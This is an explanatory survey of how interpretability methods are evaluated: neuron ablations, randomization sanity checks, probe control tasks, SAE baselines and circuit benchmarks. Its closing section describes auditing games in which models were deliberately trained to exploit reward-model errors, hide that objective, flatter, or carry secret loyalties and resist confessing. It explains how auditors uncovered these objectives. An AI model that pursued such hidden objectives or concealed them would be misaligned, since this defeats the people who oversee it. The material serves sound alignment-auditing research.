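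In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

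Because of the words "at once", a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would pass, yet ablating it everywhere would damage both. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these are mostly related to the fact. A test that deletes one neuron at a time would miss most of these neurons.

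Neurons also compare well with SAEs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods. Neurons usually detect harmful text better than keyword search, but not better than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than trained classifiers, and neurons, unlike SAEs, need no extra training.

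### Deletion tests for neurons

If neurons are good enough units, evaluation becomes simpler in some ways. Researchers can ablate part of the model itself, without reconstruction error or a second network that could cause a bad result. SAE benchmarks would need to include neurons as a standard baseline, alongside the randomized SAEs that already match trained ones on several tests. Artificial test beds would also need versions without superposition, since an SAE that does well on SynthSAEBench may be solving a problem that real models mostly don't have.

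The old questions about deletion would remain. For example, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few. At every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This is a sufficiency test for neurons, and it suggests that a small share of them is enough at any one token for the model to predict nearly as well. But zeroing weak activations is a mild form of removal, because they are already near zero. The test also can't show that people understand the neurons that remain.

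The percentage depends on the model and on which neurons count. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from a research group on the forum LessWrong, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models:

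| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert untouched because it processes every token. With that expert included, their own model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai concludes that larger models aren't clean in the sense of needing few neurons. That doesn't contradict Cammarata's main claim, which is about whether each neuron has an understandable function. But an explanation that lists 286,000 neurons for one token is too long to read, even if every neuron has a clear label.

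Tigges and colleagues also tested the labels, using a method that goes further than automatic labelling in SAEBench. A language model reads a description of a neuron and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers ablate the neuron, substitute the predicted values, and measure how much of the damage from ablation this reverses. For strong activations, the predictions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. A description would help little if it were wrong about what activates the neuron, or if it were right but didn't allow the model to predict how strongly. The descriptions also let a model distinguish texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy, but this task is easier because a vague description of the topic could be enough.

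## Comparison with random models and random explanations

An explanation can score well because of the test itself, so researchers need to know what the same procedure returns when there is nothing to find. They can randomize the model, which removes whatever it learned from data. If a method gives the same explanation for the trained and randomized models, it isn't explaining what the model learned. Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomize the explanation, as Basu and Chakraborty did with random sets of tokens.

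### Randomizing an image classifier

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they computed a saliency map for a trained classifier, replaced its weights with random numbers, and computed the map for the same picture again. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down to the first, and also one at a time. In the second, they trained a new network of the same design on the same images with shuffled labels. This network memorized its training images, getting more than 95% of them right, but could only guess on new ones.

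The classifiers were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back to the pixels, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, did the same.

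For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. A bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the absolute values of the scores kept much of their original order. But when the comparison included the scores' signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

This happens because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their average gradients are 3, −2, 4 and −1. The scores are 0, 0, 4 and −1. With random gradients of −1, 5, −2 and 3, the scores are 0, 0, −2 and 3. The signs and order change, but both maps are blank where the picture is black, so both show the outline of the digit.

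Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier. Its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A person can easily take the outline of a bird as evidence that the classifier recognised the bird.

### Objections to the randomization test

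Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may explain the failures. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A faithful map for the trained network marks the digit, and so may a faithful map for a random network that responds to any bright stroke. The two maps then agree even if the method depends on the model.

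They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another task, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients now both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, and their maps clearly differed from those for the random networks.

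Yona and Greenfeld show example maps and don't measure the difference over many images, but the examples are enough to prove that guided backpropagation can reflect what a model has learned. They don't show that it does so for ordinary photographs, where its maps hardly changed. Someone inspecting the map for a single photograph can't tell whether that map depends on the model.

The test's result also depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored each combination of network and method by judging the maps by eye for features such as a change of texture. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, but two versions of guided backpropagation scored only 1 on Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation differs from plain gradients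 only at units that set negative values to zero. EfficientDet-D0 has no such units, so the two methods are nearly the same on that network.

A further objection is to using the randomization test to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), compared it with a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Several of these researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods tested. The deletion test replaced the regions that each map ranked highest with blurred patches. LRP and guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, but the randomization test put guided backpropagation well behind the gradient methods.

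Binder and colleagues trace part of this gap to the measure of similarity between maps. For two maps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. For identical maps the factor is 1. For two maps of independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor, which counts as an almost perfect result. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore beat nearly every real method. Gradient maps are noisy, so they benefit from this.

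The rest of the gap comes from the parts of the network that stay the same. When only the top layers are randomized, the lower layers keep their trained weights. If the lower layers don't respond to smooth grass, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map gives the grass a low score before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. When a group of activations makes a positive total contribution to a later neuron through random weights, another group of the same size but a tenth as strong contributes more only about 3% of the time. Binder and colleagues found that in a residual network, where connections carry activations past each block of layers, the scores for the 1,000 categories were still correlated with the original scores after one layer was randomized, so a map that changed completely would be wrong.

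Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed even when every layer was random, and the argument about trained lower layers doesn't apply in that case. Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test but would use it only to check whether randomization has an effect. A failure shows that a map can't distinguish the trained model from the randomized one on the pictures tested, so it can't show what training changed for those pictures. A pass rules out only this fault. Plain gradients pass, but when Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that gradients marked as important and trained a new network on the rest, gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random.

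### Control tasks for probes

In language research, the best-known random control is for probes. It leaves the model unchanged and randomizes the labels the probe learns. If a probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy, the activations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, the number of real part-of-speech tags. A word keeps its tag wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the tags only by recognising each word and memorizing the answer. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. The table gives results in percent for ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The MLP probes have a hidden layer between input and output, and the linear probe has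 none:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help, but making the hidden layer much smaller did.

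Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors. The second layer was only 0.3 points above the untrained network in accuracy, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network rely mostly on word identity, which is harder to recover from ELMo's second layer.

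Their method assumes that the activations contain nothing about the random tags, so any success in predicting them comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, but another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. Activations encode which word is present, and the word determines the random tag, so the control task measures how easily a probe can recover the word as well as how much it can memorize.

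Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

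### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are open to the same objection as saliency maps, because people judge them largely by whether their latents look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found latents that seemed interpretable.

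The labels for such latents can be correct, because a random transformer still receives real text and its activations depend on which tokens are present. A latent that is active on the word "bread" should be labeled "bread" even if the network has learned nothing. A high score therefore shows only that the latent follows some pattern in the text, and people usually want to know more than that about the model.

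### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized part of the SAE. To check first whether SAEs can find known features, they made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and set to use about 20 at a time, and compared every true direction with the closest latent.

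When all features were equally common, three of the designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 67% of their variance, but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, one of the three, only three of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, the fourth design, recovered 99.9% of the features. In a second version, some features were thousands of times as common as others, as in real language models. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Missing the rare features adds little to an SAE's total reconstruction error.

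Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 latents for each activation. BatchTopK only has to average 20 over a batch, so it can use more latents for some activations than for others. They think this freedom lets training settle on other sets of directions that reconstruct the data well, but they didn't test the explanation. The advantage also disappeared on a real language model, where TopK's randomized versions were as competitive as those of other designs.

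For the real activations, they trained ordinary SAEs and three kinds with random parts. In the frozen decoder version, the latents' directions keep their random starting values. In the frozen encoder version, the weights that determine which latents are active keep theirs, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn. In the soft-frozen version, each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

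The table shows average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active at a time. The causal editing test is RAVEL:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
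| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored about 0.87 on interpretability, measured by automatic labelling, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

That conclusion is sound for the soft-frozen version's results on interpretability and editing, but "match" is too strong for the results as a whole. Across all models, layers and frozen versions, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so the interpretability test does detect random activation patterns.

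The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of about 0.31, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681. The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on the looser limit, but the encoder is still free to learn in both versions.

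Some of the close results on causal editing may be due to how the test is scored. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing should score about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored about 0.53 and the frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. One of those frozen SAEs explained no variance and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485. Similar scores in that range are therefore weak evidence about either kind of SAE. The comparison on Gemma's layer 12 is more informative because the trained SAE scored well above 0.5. A fully frozen decoder did clearly worse there.

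Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs and recommend reporting the gap to each baseline instead of a single verdict. Beating all three baselines by a wide margin would be better evidence for an SAE than a high score alone.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations shown. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant by chance.

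*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and needs the same kind of statistics. Its opening example uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the activations correlate with sentiment at the 5% level, and a probe predicts sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe would still beat chance because a random network passes on real information about the words.

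The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomized models. If $T$ is the score for the trained model and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores for $B$ randomized ones, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized models with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomized models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies the test to three sets of probes, with 100 randomized models each. For sentiment in BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model did clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized models. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomized models.

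The third example tests whether Pythia-160M, a small language model, represents where places are. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations for place names. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. When random layers processed these trained embeddings, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers kept it slightly above the starting level. The trained model was significantly better by its last layers, but most of what the probe found was already in the word embeddings.

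A non-significant result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. BERT's advantage over random models grew steadily in the later layers, and the probes may miss information in a form they can't read.

### Random circuits and flexible alignments

Circuits need similar tests, because randomly chosen heads can preserve much of a model's accuracy, as Nur'aini and colleagues found for Buginese. In 2024, Shi and colleagues added hypothesis tests to criteria such as faithfulness, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the closest existing version of what it recommends.

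The p-value formula also works for random circuits. If a circuit of 26 heads recovers 87% of the logit difference, and two of 99 random sets of 26 heads do at least as well, the p-value is 3/100. This would show that the choice of heads matters in the trained model. To learn whether the search would find an equally good circuit in an untrained model, a researcher would still have to repeat the entire search on randomized models.

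The second kind of comparison is especially important for distributed alignment search and related methods, which fit a mapping between a model's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that these methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

Hewitt and Liang's warning about probes helps explain how this can happen. If activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them. Similarly, a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from a random network's activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. Swapping those variables between runs may then have exactly the effect the algorithm predicts, even though the mapping does the computation. With no limit on the mapping, researchers could align a random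 network with almost any algorithm. Limiting the mapping to rotations, as distributed alignment search does, makes this harder, but Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction even after randomizing an MLP's weights.

### Other controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure, and a random model helps with only some of them:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Remedy |
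|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample or the random seed, or comes from too many uncorrected tests | Repeated runs, error bars and corrections |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the model badly | Report how much error remains |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Narrow the allowed explanations or intervene in more ways |
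| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | Choose a control that fits the claim |

Researchers often find a concept with a probe and claim that the network computes it, but the probe's result alone doesn't support that claim. The random layers in the Pythia experiment were a good control because they kept the trained embeddings. Randomizing the embeddings too would have removed the information already in them, and the comparison would have wrongly attributed that information to the trained layers.

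Other claims need different controls. To test whether a model's neurons are easier to interpret than other directions in its activation space, a researcher can rotate the activations at random, as Bau and colleagues did with image classifiers. A partly trained model can show whether a mechanism appears early or late in training, and training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it would do by chance. Rotating activations and shuffling labels take little compute even for large models, because neither requires retraining the model.

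None of them solves non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest of the four problems. It gives an example with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two internal parts copy the input, so $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher tests circuits by setting everything outside them to zero:

| Circuit | Output when $X = 0$ | Output when $X = 1$ | Prediction if $X = 0$ and $A$ is set to 1 |
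|---|---|---|---|
| Only $A$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $B$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on normal inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the one with only $A$ and the one with only $B$, and nothing in the model favours one over the other. Comparison with a random network wouldn't help, because all three circuits would beat it by the same margin. Setting $A$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $B$, and setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$.

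In this example, the researcher knows which two interventions to try. In a large network, backups may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would expose them. The paper recommends that researchers who can't tell the candidate explanations apart report all of them, which here means reporting that either path is enough, although published circuits usually come as a single diagram.

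## Tests with a planted answer

When nobody knows which mechanism a model uses, several explanations can fit equally well. Researchers can avoid this by planting a cue in the training data or a circuit in the network, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether an explanation finds it. Ribeiro and colleagues used snow behind wolves as the cue, and Liu and Chen used silent pathways in language models. Chanin applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders with artificial activations.

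Researchers who don't check that a model relies only on the planted feature can mistake a correct explanation for a wrong one. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell dogs from birds, using pictures in which each animal always had its own type of background. The classifier did well on backgrounds alone, so they expected a faithful heatmap to mark only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a model trained on the same data also did well on the animals alone. A heatmap that marked the dog might therefore have been right.

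### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each relied on. Guessing would give 10%:

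| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

A pasted dog matters more to the first classifier than to the second, so a faithful method should give the dog's pixels higher scores for the first. Yang and Kim measured the difference between the two scores because a useless method that gave every pixel a score of zero would pass a test that only checked for low scores on the second classifier.

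They also varied how informative the dog was. When only the bamboo forests had dogs in training, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this trend closely. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomization test, showed the dog's edges with almost equal clarity every time.

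The ranking of the other methods depended on the comparison. Plain gradients showed little contrast between the two classifiers. But within the scene classifier, plain gradients and Grad-CAM were the best at giving a pasted object less credit than the scenery it covered. In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog's pixels until adding the dog hardly changed the classifier's output. Most methods other than plain gradients and Grad-CAM still gave that area much more credit after the dog was added in over 80% of the pictures.

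Zhou and colleagues object that some of the confirming pictures were off-distribution. The scene classifier had never seen an object on a plain grey background, so it could have failed there because the picture was unfamiliar. The result for scenes without objects is stronger evidence, because those pictures are ordinary photographs.

### Making the cue indispensable

Zhou and colleagues changed the labels so that a model could succeed only by using the planted cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the species could not predict the label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every picture with one of the labels. A classifier that ignores the watermark is right about half the time. Its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test pictures is below one in $10^{40}$, so high accuracy confirms that the classifier uses the cue.

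The correct area to highlight can include places where the cue is missing. Suppose one label has a watermark at the top of the picture and the other has it at the bottom. A classifier can recognise the second label by the empty space at the top, so a heatmap that marks this space is right. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the target area $F$ as every place where the cue could appear under either label. With $s_i$ as the score of pixel $i$, they measure the share of the attribution that falls inside it:

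$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

In one test, researchers trained 100 classifiers with five kinds of artefact, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For a nearly perfect classifier, the share of a heatmap's attribution that falls in the target areas should be close to 100%. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, did best of the five heatmap methods tested, with an average of 69% of its attribution in target areas that covered 40% of the picture. A heatmap of random scores would put 40% there.

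Results also varied with the artefact. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. SHAP did better when the watermark's lettering was larger, but developers most need help finding faint artefacts.

For text, Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent classifier with attention learned to use the articles and reached over 97% accuracy. But only 8.6% of its attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. This is better evidence in the attention dispute than a correlation with gradients, because we know which words determine the label. It shows that attention weights can fail to identify those words. However, the classifier may have got the information by attending to neighbouring words, whose vectors can also carry it.

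### Word shortcuts

Random labels leave nothing to learn except the cue, whereas real models usually pick up shortcuts alongside the intended task. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the original task and added a shortcut to it. They used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To each dataset they added 20% more examples, made by inserting special tokens into existing texts and setting the label according to a rule. They tested three kinds of rule:

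- One token determines the label.
- One token determines the label, but only if a second token is also present.
- Two tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by measuring accuracy on new texts that all contained it. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, so they had learned the rule. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in these texts predicted the label. For the two-token rules, they also put single special tokens into ordinary training texts, to keep the models from treating any text with such a token as a separate kind of input.

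The main score is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that an attribution method ranks at the top. For a two-token rule, it counts how many of the two are in the top two places. These are results for short film reviews:

| Attribution method | Recurrent, one token | Recurrent, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
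| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Gradient times input was the best method for ordered pairs in the recurrent network and one of the two worst in BERT. The length of the gradient did poorly in the recurrent network and well in BERT. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length gave poor results in BERT, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel out.

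Methods that worked on a simple shortcut didn't always work on a harder one. In long film reviews, gradient times input found every one-token shortcut in the recurrent network, but its precision was only 0.35 when the shortcut required a second token. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but this gap is large. Madsen and colleagues retrained models on masked text and also found that the best method depends on the model and the task. A developer searching for an unknown shortcut doesn't know which kind to expect, and so can't use Bastings and colleagues' scores to pick the best method in advance.

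### Transformers with known circuits

Planted cues can test attributions, but testing a circuit requires a model whose internal steps are known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that builds such a model from a short program. The compiler turns operations on single positions into MLPs and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. Each variable in the program gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses.

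One program sorts a list of different numbers. For the input 3, 1, 2, the first attention layer and MLP count, for each number, how many others are smaller, which gives 2, 0 and 1. These counts are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from zero. A second attention layer then moves each number to its position to produce 1, 2, 3. An explanation of this model is correct if it describes these steps.

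In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, a program that ablates connections and discards those with little effect, on two Tracr models. Using zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits exactly. The circuit for X-Proportion has 10 edges, though which edges are correct depends on the choice of ablation. The circuit for the model that reverses lists has 15 edges.

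Tracr models are an unusually easy target because, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. The researchers therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same programs. During training, they swapped activations between runs in both the Tracr model and the new one, and trained the new one to give the same output as the Tracr model. Parts outside the intended circuit could still contribute to the answer, so they also swapped the activations of those parts and penalised any change in the output.

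Gupta and colleagues trained the models until they passed every such swap on validation data. Mean ablation also changed the output only when it was applied to parts of the circuit, but zero ablation changed it when applied to parts outside the circuit too. This could mean that the planted circuits aren't quite the true ones, although zero ablation has also given misleading results in ordinary models.

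The collection has 86 models, including one for a simplified version of the indirect object task. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare circuit-finding methods by how well they ranked the true edges above the others. ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, with no significant difference between them, while basic attribution patching did poorly. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits researchers had worked out by hand, hadn't shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

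*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more programs to InterpBench because the original collection has too few to train a network that finds circuits in new models.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a whole language model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known game, which Anthropic ran in 2025 using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted flaw involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The organisers wrote documents about 52 invented errors that reward models make, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

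To confirm that Claude had learned a general objective and not just 47 habits, the researchers tested it on the other five errors, which no training example had shown it how to exploit. It exploited these more often after the training. It also exploited new errors described in the prompt, and did this more than it followed the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, when the prompt described those instead.

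Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the flaw was:

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and SAEs | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data and SAEs | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 70 | No |

The first team had only one researcher, who gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which SAE latents were active. One latent led straight to the planted documents. Team 3 began the model's replies with phrases such as a reminder not to mention something, and noticed references to reward models. The team was about to search the data for these references when another clue led it to the documents.

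The table makes SAEs look faster than they were. Teams 1 and 2 started as one team, which the organisers split after one member solved the game in 90 minutes. The remaining SAE users took longer than the team without SAEs. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search for texts with a similar meaning could have replaced Team 1's method, although SAEs beat such searches on some other prompts. Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than SAEs. The planted documents made up only one in 10,000 of the texts provided, but they stated the answer openly.

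*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that a person who knows the answer can't play the same auditing game again. Expert auditors are also hard to recruit. Researchers have since begun to use AI agents as auditors. They have also released a public copy of the model, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

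Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which makes 56 models. All of them showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model:

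| Additional tool | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion outside the chat format, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Fixed openings for the model's replies, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group of models. Five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations.

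These figures measure how well one agent uses a tool, not how much useful information the tool provides. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. A more capable auditor might get more from SAEs.

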